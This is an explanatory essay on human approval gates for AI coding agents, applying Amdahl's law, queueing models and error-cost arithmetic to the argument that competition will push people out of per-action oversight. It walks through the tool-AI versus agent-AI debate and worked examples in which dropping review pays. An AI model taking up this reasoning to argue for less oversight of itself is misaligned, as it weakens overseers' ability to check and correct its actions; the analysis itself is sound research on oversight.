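# Human approval latency and the Amdahl's-law case for removing oversight of AI agents

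## The argument and the terms it uses

A coding agent is an AI system that works on software by reading files, editing them and running commands on a programmer's computer. Some coding agents wait for a person to approve or reject each command. As the agent gets faster, waiting takes up a larger share of the job's total time, and the agent's owner would gain more by removing the approval step. Several writers on AI have concluded that competition will push people out of this step, whether or not anybody thinks this is wise. Their argument relies on Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering for how much faster a whole job gets when only one part of it speeds up.

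Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a convenient example, since its documentation reproduces the question that the user sees. Say a programmer has asked for a bug fix. The agent edits the code, and the next step is to run the project's tests. A box appears on the screen with a short description of the step, the exact command, and a question about whether to go ahead. The programmer has four possible answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again about this sort of command; yes, and switch to a mode in which a second AI model reviews actions instead; and no. The command doesn't run until the programmer picks one. If the programmer has gone to lunch, the agent waits until after lunch. (Two of the three ways of saying yes also cut down the number of later questions.)

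An approval gate is a point where an automated process stops until a person says yes or no. Approval latency is the time from the agent's request to the answer, including the time the request sits unread. That unread time can be most of the latency, since someone may take forty minutes to notice a request to run a test command and ten seconds to judge it. Per-action approval means that a person approves every consequential step before it runs. Claude Code's Manual mode comes close. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent reads files freely in that mode but stops before most edits, shell commands and network access.

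Approval latency matters more as agents get faster. Suppose a job takes thirty minutes of the agent's own work and ten minutes of approval latency, so that approval is a quarter of the total. If a new model does the agent's part ten times faster, the job takes thirteen minutes, ten of them approval. A programmer who turns off the approval requests finishes in three minutes.

There is usually another approval step at the end of the job. The agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change to the code that waits for review before anyone merges it into the main version.

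### Approval, interruption and review afterwards

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for several arrangements that behave quite differently when the machine speeds up. For an argument about delay, the important difference is whether the machine has to wait for a person. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight broadly, as the means by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. It traces "human in the loop" to more than one field, including aviation, where an operator must prevent harm, and autonomous weapons, where an operator must authorise consequential acts.

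When a person must approve an action in advance, the agent waits for the answer, so a slow answer delays the job. A supervisor with the power to interrupt watches the agent work and can stop it. This takes the supervisor's attention but doesn't delay the agent unless the supervisor steps in. In review afterwards, a person reads the record of the agent's actions to find errors and reverse whatever is still reversible. This also takes labour and can't prevent the first mistake, but the agent never has to wait.

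A pull request review is a gate on the merge and an after-the-fact review of everything else, because it happens after the agent has written the code and run its commands but before the code is merged. A team that switches off approval prompts for commands but keeps pull requests therefore still has a gate, at a later point in the work.

Speed also hurts the other two arrangements, but in a different way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster and at greater scale than their overseers can follow, a problem that compounds with the number of agents. A saturated supervisor stops seeing what the agents do but doesn't slow them down, and it may be a long time before anyone notices.

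### Where the argument comes from

The dispute started over machines far more powerful than a coding assistant. In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was evaluating the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that feared a superintelligent machine with goals at odds with human ones. He discussed it by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who thought well of the institute. On the call and in the emails that followed, they argued over Karnofsky's suggestion that if a computer can predict the result of each possible action, its designers can have it report the answer and leave the acting to people (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). His example was Google Maps, which finds a route but doesn't drive the car.

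A year later, Karnofsky (2012) defined tool AI and agent AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Both first calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the data they have. A tool AI then shows the result to a person in a usable form, while an agent AI carries out the action. On these definitions, Claude Code in Manual mode is a hybrid. It works as a tool until a person approves an action, then as an agent, with only the approval gate in between. Tallinn had already pointed out that such a barrier would be thin, since a trivial extra program could execute the tool's answers, and Karnofsky had granted that this was probably right.

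Tallinn briefly made an early version of the latency argument in an email of 25 May 2011. He suggested that groups running competing systems would be under enormous pressure to cut the time each system spends idle, such as when "waiting for next human interaction". Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but didn't think it very relevant. He expected the first reckless owner of such a machine to win outright before competition over idle time began, and he thought even a reckless owner would be afraid to let it loose. His answer assumes one decisive winner. Companies that use coding agents compete with many rivals, week after week, so Tallinn's picture seems to fit them better.

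In his 2012 post, Karnofsky also imagined designers removing particular steps of human review, such as review of the system's proposals for collecting data, once it was clear that those steps worked as intended. His reason for removing review was a good record, while Tallinn's was the need for speed. In practice the two may be hard to tell apart, because a firm in a hurry has an incentive to judge the record good.

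Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied the same year. Karnofsky had argued that most software naturally works by making suggestions to people, and *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* lists counterexamples, such as software that reallocates a computer's memory or changes a car's fuel mix without human approval. Yudkowsky argued that human advice is usually too burdensome to get, or adds too little, to be worth asking for. He admitted that he had tried to specify what people gain by approving a machine's suggestion and hadn't got very far. The burden of asking can at least be measured in time.

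*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern first published in 2016 and has revised since, gives the fullest economic version of the argument. Half of the essay is about intelligence, and argues that systems that can act, and so choose their own data and experiments, should learn better than systems that can't. The economic half argues that the human becomes a handicap as the AI's steps speed up, because the human is then the slowest step. For example, if a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the rest can make it more than twice as fast. The gain from replacing the person grows as the AI improves, and Gwern argues that it may eventually justify a replacement that is worse in many respects, so long as it is cheaper or quicker.

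Gwern also claims that human review can make results worse. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, humans mainly picked among the program's suggestions. By his account, from around 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, and humans now contribute mainly by preparing openings. He also says that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents, and that it is unclear whether a human pilot makes flying safer on balance. He thinks reviewers lose their skill, as drivers who follow satellite navigation do, until they introduce more errors than they fix.

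The share of accidents that investigators attribute to pilots can't show whether pilots help, because it leaves out the accidents that pilots averted. Chess is better evidence, but it is a narrow case because winning means the same thing for players and programs, whereas a programmer at an approval gate is partly checking whether the agent has understood what was wanted. The point about lost skill has more support. Mitchell and colleagues review research in which heavy users of automation become less practised and less alert, and they mention experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. But they conclude nearly the opposite of what Gwern does. They want developers and employers to support the overseer by adding deliberate friction to the interface, rotating staff and providing practice that keeps skills up. Evidence that a reviewer is doing badly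 isn't enough by itself to decide between removing the reviewer and fixing the job.

Gwern also concedes that legal regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about failures that strike many systems at once (his example is someone hacking a fleet of drones) "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there. In the economic half of the essay, he therefore predicts a persistent pressure more firmly than an outcome. Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which Gwern lists among his links, disputes even that, arguing that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

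Karnofsky once thought that the difference between tools and agents might explain why so few experts worried about AI, but he gave up that view in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). His longer personal account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, includes a technical reason. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, seemed like it might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. Approval delay played no part in the change, and he still saw some potential in tools.

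The sceptics of tool AI were right that people would build agents, which companies now sell to millions. But many of those agents came with approval gates, a compromise that neither side discussed much in 2012, and it is unclear whether the gates will last.

### The premises

The argument has five steps when applied to approval gates, and each depends on a condition that is easy to take for granted.

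1. The AI's part of the job gets faster and cheaper. The gain has to show up in the finished job, and not only in how quickly the agent writes. An agent that produces a fix in one minute may still need two hours for the tests to run. In that case the model's speed hardly matters, and neither does a five-minute approval.

2. Human review does not speed up to match. The time per decision must stay roughly where it is, and the number of decisions per job must not fall. The number is probably the weaker spot. Someone who approves one plan in place of forty commands has made review much faster without reading any faster.

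3. Review therefore comes to take up most of the time. This holds only if the rest of the work really is stuck until the answer arrives. A programmer with six agents can leave one waiting while five carry on; that one job is late, but the day's output may barely drop, at least until requests come in faster than one person can answer them. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which puts human thinking in the place of the part that Amdahl's law cannot speed up, mentions another way out: use the agents to do more routine work in the same time. That helps if the extra work doesn't bring its own approvals with it.

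4. Those who drop review beat those who keep it. Speed or cost has to be what rivals actually compete on, and the mistakes a reviewer would have caught have to cost the firm less than it saves. It is the firm's own loss that counts here. If the damage falls on customers or strangers, a firm may come out ahead by dropping a review that was well worth having. Gwern's claims about chess and pilots belong to this step, because if reviewers add more errors than they remove, there is no loss to set against the time.

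5. So review disappears. Whoever feels the pressure must also have the power to remove the gate, with no law, insurer or customer insisting on it. There must also be no halfway arrangement that recovers most of the time. Claude Code is already a test of this. On its Pro, Max and Team plans sessions now normally start in auto mode, where the second model reviews actions in the user's place, and Anthropic recommends that mode for long tasks and for reducing "prompt fatigue". Enterprise plans still start in Manual mode by default, and no mode automatically approves the deletion of certain critical files and folders. As a forecast about per-action approval, the argument looks fairly good on this evidence. It is much less clear that it holds for oversight in general, since the same user can still interrupt the agent and can still refuse the pull request.

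## Why the gain from removing review grows as AI gets faster

To derive Amdahl's law, say that the part of the job that gets faster used to take a share p of the total time and now runs s times as fast. It then takes p/s of the original total, while everything else still takes 1 − p, so the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

However large s gets, p/s stays above zero, so the overall speedup stays below 1 / (1 − p). If a fifth of the job stays as slow as before, the whole job can't run more than five times as fast.

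Amdahl's law goes back to a short conference paper that contains no equations. Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, argued against machines built from many processors working side by side. About 40% of the instructions in production runs were "data management housekeeping", which seemed inherently sequential. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but probably couldn't cut it to a third, so he put the limit on throughput at five to seven times the sequential rate. The lower figure follows from halving the share, which leaves 20% of the original work sequential. The modern version of the law is a general formula that covers any part of a job and any kind of speedup. Hill and Marty (2007) restated it for chip designers in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*.

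If a job takes 50 minutes of AI work followed by 10 minutes of human review, the AI's share p is five-sixths, so speeding up the AI can make the whole job at most six times faster.

| Speed of the AI's part | AI work | Review | Whole job | Review's share | Gain from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 min | 10 min | 60 min | 17% | 1.2 times |
| 10 times faster | 5 min | 10 min | 15 min | 67% | 3 times |
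| 100 times faster | 0.5 min | 10 min | 10.5 min | 95% | 21 times |

The argument rests mainly on the last column. With review in place, a model that is a hundred times faster finishes the job only 5.7 times faster, and no model can raise that speedup above six. Without review, the speedup has no limit. The gain from removing review is 1 + s/5 in this example, so it keeps growing as models get faster, even though the reviewer is equally quick and careful in every row.

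In every row, though, dropping review saves the same ten minutes per job. For an owner with only one job, that is the whole gain, however fast the model is. An owner with an endless supply of jobs, run one after another for eight hours, gains more as the model gets faster. At the original speed, the owner finishes 8 jobs a day with review and 9.6 without it. At ten times the speed, the totals are 32 and 96, and at a hundred times, about 46 and 960. The argument therefore applies mainly to owners who have a backlog, or who have rivals that can win the customer in those ten minutes.

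Gwern's claim that a person who accounts for half the latency caps the speedup at two is correct, since 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2. Gwern also writes that removing a step that takes 10% of the time can raise output by at most 10%. The correct figure is about 11%, because the job then takes 90% as long and can run 1/0.9 times as often. The gap is small here but grows with the step's share of the time. Correcting it helps Gwern's case, since removing a step that takes 95% of the time multiplies output by twenty.

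It's also easy to misread the human share, because it rises as the agent gets faster. Mathews (2026), in *Amdahl's law for AI agents*, a post on the software company Electric's blog, gives the ceiling on speedup as 1/H, where H is the share of the workflow that needs human judgment. In his example, improvements cut an agent's research time from two hours to thirty seconds, while his own review still takes thirty minutes. Measured with the slow agent, H is 20% and the ceiling is five times. Measured with the fast agent, H is 98% and there is less than 2% left to gain. The two figures are consistent because speeding up the research has already achieved nearly all of the fivefold gain.

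A 21-fold gain also requires the AI's part to be a hundred times faster from start to finish, and adding agents may not achieve that. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) timed teams of AI agents on tasks divided up in advance. Highly sequential tasks gained almost nothing from extra agents. Even on the most divisible tasks, the teams' speedup fell well short of the limit set by Amdahl's law.

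The same arithmetic applies to anything that shortens review, and removing it is only the most drastic way to do that. Amdahl concluded that faster parallel processing was wasted effort unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much. Hill and Marty find that tripling the speed of the sequential part can be worthwhile even if it takes nine times the chip resources, because the rest of the chip sits idle while that part runs. Similarly, in the bottom row of the table, another tenfold increase in the model's speed would cut the job from 10.5 minutes to 10.05, whereas halving the review time would cut it to 5.5. An owner who has already paid for a very fast agent should be willing to pay a good deal for faster review.

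Wang (2026) gives a comparable example from chip design in *Between Spark and Silicon*, using invented numbers. A design cycle takes 100 units of time, with 20 spent generating the design and 80 on checking and review. Making the generator twenty times faster cuts the cycle to 81. If engineers can also reuse three-quarters of the test evidence from the previous version, the cycle falls to 32.5, including the extra bookkeeping.

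### Work that overlaps the wait

The formula adds the agent's time to the reviewer's, which is right only if one waits while the other works. Wang points out that real design work isn't strictly sequential. The elapsed time depends on the longest chain of steps that must happen in order, and a faster generator may save no time if its output was already waiting for a review slot.

An agent can also keep working while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that need a missing piece of information from a busy person and can meanwhile do any work that doesn't depend on the answer. The paper includes separate penalties for delay, for interrupting the person and for the time they spend answering. In this model, having more independent work can make it worthwhile to ask sooner, because the answer may arrive while the agent is still busy. The agents are asking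 for information rather than permission, but the timing works the same way.

Suppose that in the 50-and-10-minute job the agent asks for approval after 20 minutes and has 30 minutes of work left that doesn't depend on the answer. The review fits inside those 30 minutes and adds no time to the job. If the agent is ten times faster, the remaining work takes 3 minutes and the job takes 12. At a hundred times the original speed, the agent has only 18 seconds of work to do during the ten-minute review. The faster the agent, the less of the review it can overlap with other work, so dropping review goes from saving no time to making the job about 20 times faster. That rise is even steeper than the one in the table.

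A fast agent can fill the rest of its wait for approval only by working on other jobs. The number of reviews people can complete then becomes the limit, and that number depends on queues and labour.

### Bigger jobs

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected to Amdahl's assumption that the job stays the same size. His group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three engineering simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. The serial share was between 0.4% and 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives speedups of roughly 110 to 200, but the group reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.

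His explanation was that people who get a more powerful machine usually enlarge the problem, using a finer grid or more time steps, until the run again takes as long as they are willing to wait. So he held the running time fixed and let the problem grow. If serial work takes up a share q of the run on the large machine, the speedup with N processors is q + (1 − q)N, which grows without limit as N increases.

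The same reasoning changes the result in the approval example. If the job grows in proportion to the model's speed, it still takes 50 minutes of AI work and 10 of review. A model that is ten times faster does 500 minutes' worth of the old work in its 50 minutes, so the overall speedup is 1/6 + (5/6 × 10), or 8.5. For a model a hundred times faster, it is 83.5. Review still takes ten minutes in sixty, so removing it speeds up the job by a factor of 1.2 however fast the model is, and the incentive to remove it no longer grows as models get faster.

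But this needs a reviewer who can check ten times as much work in the same ten minutes. If review time grows in proportion to output, the bigger job needs 100 minutes of review and takes a total of 150 minutes. At the AI's original speed it would have taken 600 minutes, so the speedup is fourfold, the same as Amdahl's law gives for the original job when the AI works ten times as fast.

In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (1996), Shi argued that the two laws are identical and that the dispute came from misunderstanding them. The example supports this. At the old speed, the bigger job would have taken 510 minutes, including ten minutes of review, so review is 2% of it and Amdahl's formula also gives 8.5. Whether the optimistic or the pessimistic answer is right depends on how much longer reviewers take when there is more to check.

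Review time could fall or rise as AI gets faster. Mathews describes an agent at his company that made one change across 67 files in 20 to 30 minutes. He spent only a few minutes on the pull request, because an automated test suite had done most of the checking. He also expects teams to use the time saved on harder projects, which bring new decisions for people to make, so that the human share falls and then rises again. Review could also grow faster than the work. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on scientific discovery with AI, includes a simple model in which checking effort grows as the length of the output raised to a power of one or more. If the power were 1.5, a change ten times as long would take about 32 times as long to check, and a team would do better to submit ten small changes. But the power is an assumption, so measured review times are better evidence.

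### The novelty bottleneck

*The Novelty Bottleneck*, by Jacky Liang, is about how human effort grows with the size of a task. Liang treats a task as a series of E small decisions. For a share ν of them, the agent can't predict what the person wants, and the person has to spell it out. The person also has to check the output, correct errors and divide the task into pieces, each at some fixed average cost per decision. Total human effort is then

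H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E,

where the three c's are the costs per decision of checking, correcting and dividing. Twice the task takes twice the effort. A better agent makes the bracket smaller, but H stays proportional to E unless all four terms reach zero together, at which point effort no longer depends on the size of the task. This puts Liang on the pessimistic side of the Gustafson question for any work with something new in it.

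Liang calls the proportionality "essentially bookkeeping", since it follows almost immediately from the assumptions. There are five of these:

- The decisions are independent of one another. If one general instruction can settle many of them, the effort of specifying may grow more slowly than the task.
- Each decision is either novel or routine, in constant proportion. Allowing for degrees of novelty softens the picture but leaves effort proportional to size.
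- Checking means inspecting the output. Automated tests and formal proofs can break this link.
- The person knows in advance what they want. If they find out only by reacting to drafts, they are needed even more.
- The agent doesn't learn during the task. If it learned fast enough, the effort of specifying would grow only with the logarithm of E. Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to fail.

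The paper also simulates four imaginary agents on tasks with 10 to 5,000 decisions. The fitted exponents lie between 0.999 and 1.004, where 1 means that human effort grows in exact proportion to the number of decisions. This result was almost guaranteed, because the program adds human effort at a constant average rate for every decision. Liang writes that the simulations don't "prove" the model, and they don't test it either. A test would have to time real people on tasks of different sizes. The field studies that Liang cites in support mostly measure whether people get more done with AI, not how their effort grows with the size of the task.

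Liang's simulations assume that, for tasks in which 30% of decisions are novel, an ordinary agent needs 0.84 units of human effort per decision and a much better one needs 0.36. Of that 0.36, telling the agent what to do takes 0.30 and checking its output takes only 0.02. Liang chose these figures and didn't measure them. But if real work is at all similar, most of the human time that a very good agent still needs is spent deciding what it should do, and an owner can't get that time back by switching off approvals.

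### Adding the errors that review prevents

Everything so far has counted time, as Amdahl's law does. On that measure review is pure cost, and the best amount of it is always none. The comparison an owner should make also includes what goes wrong without review. Review is worth keeping when

(chance of an error) × (chance that review catches it) × (loss if it gets through) > cost of delay + cost of the reviewer's labour.

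If reviewers introduce errors of their own, as Gwern thinks they do in chess, the expected loss from those comes off the left-hand side.

Suppose each job earns $100, the agent makes a damaging error in one job in fifty, and each such error costs $3,000. The reviewer catches half of the errors, and ten minutes of the reviewer's time cost $15. Review then avoids an average loss of $30 per job. If nobody minds a ten-minute delay, review is worth keeping however fast the agent is, because the agent's speed doesn't appear in the inequality.

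A faster agent makes review more expensive because it could do more work in the time it spends waiting. Suppose the owner has a backlog and the agent sits idle during review. An unreviewed job earns $40 on average, which is $100 less $60 in expected losses. During a ten-minute review, the original agent could have done a fifth of another job, worth $8. Delay and labour together cost $23, which is less than review saves, so the owner should keep it. An agent ten times faster could have done two more jobs, worth $80, and one a hundred times faster could have done twenty, worth $800. At either speed, the delay costs more than the $60 per job that review could at most save, so the owner should remove review, even though it prevents as many errors per job as before. This is the strongest version of the argument for removal because it holds even when the cost of errors is counted.

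The argument holds only if unreviewed jobs make money. If a damaging error costs $6,000, the average unreviewed job loses $20, and a faster agent loses money faster. The argument also fails if the agent can spend the ten-minute wait on other jobs that people will also review, at least until the reviewers run out of hours. Better models make fewer errors, which weakens the case for review, but owners may then trust them with jobs where an error costs more, which strengthens it.

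*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) formalizes the comparison for a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI unchecked, or hand it over and check the result. It defines the verification surplus as the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance that the worker notices, times the value of a correction after subtracting the cost of redoing the work, minus the cost of checking. The worker's best choice can change abruptly with a small difference in efficiency, so one worker may do everything by hand while a colleague who is slightly less efficient at the manual work hands it all over and checks nothing. Because the employer usually has more to lose from a failure than the worker does, a worker can rationally skip a check that the employer would have wanted.

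The chance of catching an error may also be much lower than a half. Huang and colleagues used one clinician's records on 38 diagnostic cases to show how their model could fit real data. The clinician alone matched the experts on every finding in 45% of cases, and the AI alone did so in 37%. With the AI's help, the clinician managed 39.5%, in about a third less time. Their model implies that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. One clinician is very little evidence, but at that rate the review in the $3,000 example would cost $15 of labour to avoid less than $6 of loss, so it wouldn't be worth doing however fast the AI was.

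Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the cost of automating a task to keep falling as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of checking it stays tied to human time. More and more tasks then become cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and firms gain most by running them unchecked if the damage falls mostly on other people. The cost of checking also includes the time until anyone can know whether the result was good, which is milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches and years for a venture capital investment. Experienced experts can judge sooner, but they are scarce, and if their pay rises faster than their speed, checking gets more expensive.

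## Waiting time, reviewers' labour and queues as separate costs

"The human is the bottleneck" can refer to any of four costs. Suppose a programmer is writing a design document when an agent asks for permission to change a database. The request sits unread for forty minutes. The programmer then spends ten minutes reading it and the code behind it, and afterwards needs a while to get back into the document. The wait and the review both delay the agent's job. The interruption and the programmer's pay for the review cost the employer money even if nobody needs the job done soon.

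Reducing waiting time, reviewers' labour or queues can leave the other two unchanged or make them worse. A louder notification, for example, shortens the time a request sits unread by interrupting people more.

### Unread time and reading time

Few published measurements of approval latency separate the time a request waits unread from the time spent reading it. Studies of code review often measure the time from the request to the reviewer's first feedback, which is one of the definitions that *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) collects. That time can be equally long whether the reviewer opened the change late or read it slowly.

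Meta, which runs Facebook, tracks waiting time and reviewers' labour separately. Its Time In Review measure is how long a change waits on its reviewers over all rounds of review, and its Eyeball Time measure is how long reviewers spend looking at the change (Meta, 2022). In early 2021 the median Time In Review was a few hours, and for the slowest quarter of changes it was as much as a day. Meta gave no typical figure for Eyeball Time, but it seems unlikely that reviewers spent hours looking at ordinary changes.

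Meta's experiments also suggest that changes spent much of the delay waiting to be read. A bot that reminded likely reviewers about stale changes cut the average Time In Review by 7%. In a later trial at Meta, described in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023), making one named person responsible for a review cut Time In Review by 11.6%, with no sign that people read faster. But reminders don't give reviewers more hours. Adams, Banga and colleagues reported in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) that the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling as coding agents added to the volume of changes.

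For coding agents, the closest measurement comes from Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, who collected logs of 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to the project's TraceLab website, the gaps before a user's next message made up 91.6% of the sessions' elapsed time. The model's own writing took 3.2%. Capping every gap at one hour still leaves the human share at 64.3%. The median gap was 1.4 minutes and the mean was 39.5, because a few gaps were enormous: TraceLab finds that about 90% of the idle time lay in gaps of more than an hour. Someone who replies after three hours has probably been somewhere else for most of them, so reading faster would hardly change the total. (Many of these gaps are also just people going home for the night, which may cost nobody anything.)

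These are gaps between tasks, and approvals of single commands look quite different. For Codex, TraceLab compares each tool call's total time with its running time. The difference, which includes any wait for approval, had a median of 0.16 seconds and was under about ten seconds in 99% of calls, so very few commands can have waited long for a person. Most likely, the developers had allowed most commands in advance. Per-action approval wasn't the bottleneck for this group because they had mostly stopped doing it. The remaining time went to reading results, deciding what to ask for next, and being away.

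When a person has to answer a request, the software rarely limits how long it can go unread. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) tested five harnesses, the programs that run an agent and pass its requests to the user, and four wait indefinitely for an answer.

### The reviewer's wage

If a reviewer costs $100 an hour and spends ten minutes on each job, review costs $16.67 per job. If the agent's run costs $1, the total is $17.67, and review is 94% of it. The $1 figure is realistic, since a request in the TraceLab logs cost $1.01 on average at list prices, with a median of $0.33.

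Reading time would make up 94% of the bill even if the job sat untouched all weekend. As with time under Amdahl's law, improving the agent can save only a little, since the bill would fall by just 6% even if the agent were free. Halving the reading time would cut it by 47%.

Whether $16.67 is too much depends on the alternative. If a programmer would need two hours to do the job by hand, at a cost of $200, the agent plus a careful reviewer is much cheaper. If the job is worth only $10, it isn't worth doing with a ten-minute review, and shortening the wait won't change that. The reviewer's wage therefore matters most for large numbers of small jobs, which agents make cheap to start.

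When reviewers spend less time reading, both wages and latency fall, and the review isn't always less careful. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked code reviewers' eyes and found that they took longer over code labelled as AI-written without scanning it any more thoroughly. But elapsed reading time and wages don't always change together. If two people each read half of a change, they can finish in half the time for the same total pay. Requiring both to read all of it doubles the pay and may add no time.

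### What happens when requests queue

A request can wait unread for hours even when the reviewer is attentive and never takes a break, because other requests came first.

The simplest model of this is the M/M/1 queue. One reviewer handles requests in order of arrival. Requests arrive at random moments, independently of one another, and reading times vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones. If the reviewer can handle μ requests an hour and λ arrive, the average time from request to answer is

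1 / (μ − λ) hours.

For a reviewer who handles six an hour, so that reading takes ten minutes on average, this gives:

| Requests per hour | Reviewer's time in use | Average time to answer | Unread part of it | Requests open on average | Pay per review if the reviewer does nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 min | 10 min | 1 | $33.33 |
| 5 | 83% | 60 min | 50 min | 5 | $20.00 |
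| 5.7 | 95% | 200 min | 190 min | 19 | $17.54 |
| 6 | 100% | grows without limit | grows without limit | grows without limit | $16.67 |

Going from 5 requests an hour to 5.7, a 14% increase, more than triples the latency because requests come in bunches. A reviewer with nothing to do at ten o'clock can't save that time for the rush at eleven. If requests came at even intervals and each took exactly ten minutes to review, none would wait, even at 5.7 an hour.

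By Little's law, the average number of open requests equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each stays open. This holds for almost any queue that is stable over the long run, whatever the pattern of arrivals. If five requests arrive per hour and each stays open for an hour, an average of five are open. The law can also be used to calculate average latency without timing individual requests. A team that answers ten requests an hour and usually has forty open has an average latency of four hours. The same calculation with only the unread requests gives the average time a request waits to be read.

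The last column of the table shows why it is hard to make review both quick and cheap. To answer in twenty minutes on average, this reviewer has to be free half the time. If the employer pays for the free half, each review costs $33.33. If the reviewer fills it with other work, every request interrupts that work.

Small changes in reading time also cause much larger changes in latency. At five requests an hour, one extra minute on each request raises the average time to answer from 60 minutes to 132, and one minute less lowers it to 36. So a reviewer with a full inbox has a good reason to skim. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) show formally that when human attention is congested, a reviewer who wants to keep the whole workflow moving checks only the riskier outputs and spends less time even on those.

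Their model also covers uneven reading times, using a standard formula from queueing theory:

average unread wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × average reading time.

Here ρ is the share of the reviewer's time in use, and c² is the variance of the reading times divided by the square of their average. Suppose that with AI drafts each item takes five minutes to check, but one in twenty contains an error that slips through and later takes the same reviewer another eighty minutes to repair. The average time per item falls from ten minutes to nine. But at five items an hour, the time an item waits to be read rises from 50 minutes to 64, because everything behind an eighty-minute repair has to wait for it. Bartolucci and Vivo call this divergence the variance wedge. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often real teams are in this position, but its result means that a shorter average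 handling time is poor evidence of a faster workflow.

Adding reviewers shortens the wait, especially if they share a queue. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI agents, applies the multi-reviewer version of the model to the requests that agents escalate to people. By that formula, two of the reviewers above who share ten requests an hour answer in about 33 minutes on average. If each has a separate queue of five an hour, the average rises to 60 minutes, though the total work is the same. But the model assumes that whoever is free takes the next request at once. Meta's success with naming one person suggests that people often leave a shared request for somebody else.

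None of this is enough once requests arrive as fast as people can answer them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of outputs times the review time per output must not exceed the reviewers' available time. SARC lists the remaining options as adding staff, requiring human review for fewer kinds of request, banning some actions outright, or refusing by default. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds slowing the agents down or pausing the less important ones, and recommends tracking the age of the queue separately from the time reviewers spend on each request. If an organisation chooses none of these, its reviews usually become less thorough. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that patent examiners who get fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents.

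### Parallel agents and interrupted reviewers

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves a blocked action, lets the agent work on other tasks, and resumes the action after approval. This can stop latency from being a problem, but it doesn't reduce the labour of reviewing. Suppose each agent finishes five jobs a day and the owner spends ten minutes reviewing each job. Eight agents create 40 reviews, which take six hours and forty minutes of an eight-hour day. A job may wait an hour for review, but the owner barely notices if the agents always have other work. Ten agents create 50 reviews, but the owner can do only 48, so the backlog grows by two a day. If the original eight agents become ten times faster, they'll submit 400 jobs a day, but the owner will still be able to review only 48.

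In *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, Danjou describes running a company with between five and twenty agents at once, and borrows a rule from research on drone operators. The number of agents one person can run is the time an agent works usefully on its own, divided by the time it then needs from the person. If an agent works for twenty minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, one person can run four. If the agent does the same work ten times faster, it needs those five minutes after only two minutes of work, and one person can't keep even one agent busy. Danjou manages about half a dozen on a good day. In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) advises starting only as many agents as you can properly review, which he thinks is a low single-digit number for most people.

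Two personal accounts are weak evidence, but a small study found similar numbers. For *ParallelPilot* (2026), Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced users of parallel coding agents at Microsoft, eight of whom typically ran three sessions. The users had started running several sessions at once to fill the time they spent waiting for one, but they sometimes found that an agent had been stuck on a question they hadn't seen. So running agents in parallel can fill users' waiting time while leaving some agents waiting for answers.

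Long and colleagues then gave 16 developers a tool that helps plan the sessions and shows which agents need attention. Developers finished 63% more tickets per minute with it. Neither version of the task required anyone to review or merge code, so the result measures time lost to poor coordination and late noticing, but not time spent reading. The developers also did not feel significantly more in control of the agents.

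Fourteen of these 16 developers said that switching between sessions was mentally taxing. The interruption cost of an approval request is the hardest of the four to measure, because it shows up in whatever the reviewer was doing before. Danjou cites research by Gloria Mark that found people take more than twenty minutes to return fully to an interrupted task. That figure overstates the loss, because they do other work in between (two other tasks, by Danjou's account). But even if the reviewer loses only five minutes of concentration, a request that takes ten seconds to judge costs $8.61 at $100 an hour, and all but 28 cents of that comes from the interruption. In this case, cutting the number of requests would save far more than reading each one faster.

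The person's own waiting causes switching too. In the experiment in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), people spent 35% of the agent's running time in other browser tabs. A side chat about the same task cut that to 13% and kept their minds on the work they would soon have to judge. The problem may be growing, since the analytics vendor Faros AI reports in *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* that developers handle 67% more pull requests a day where AI use is high.

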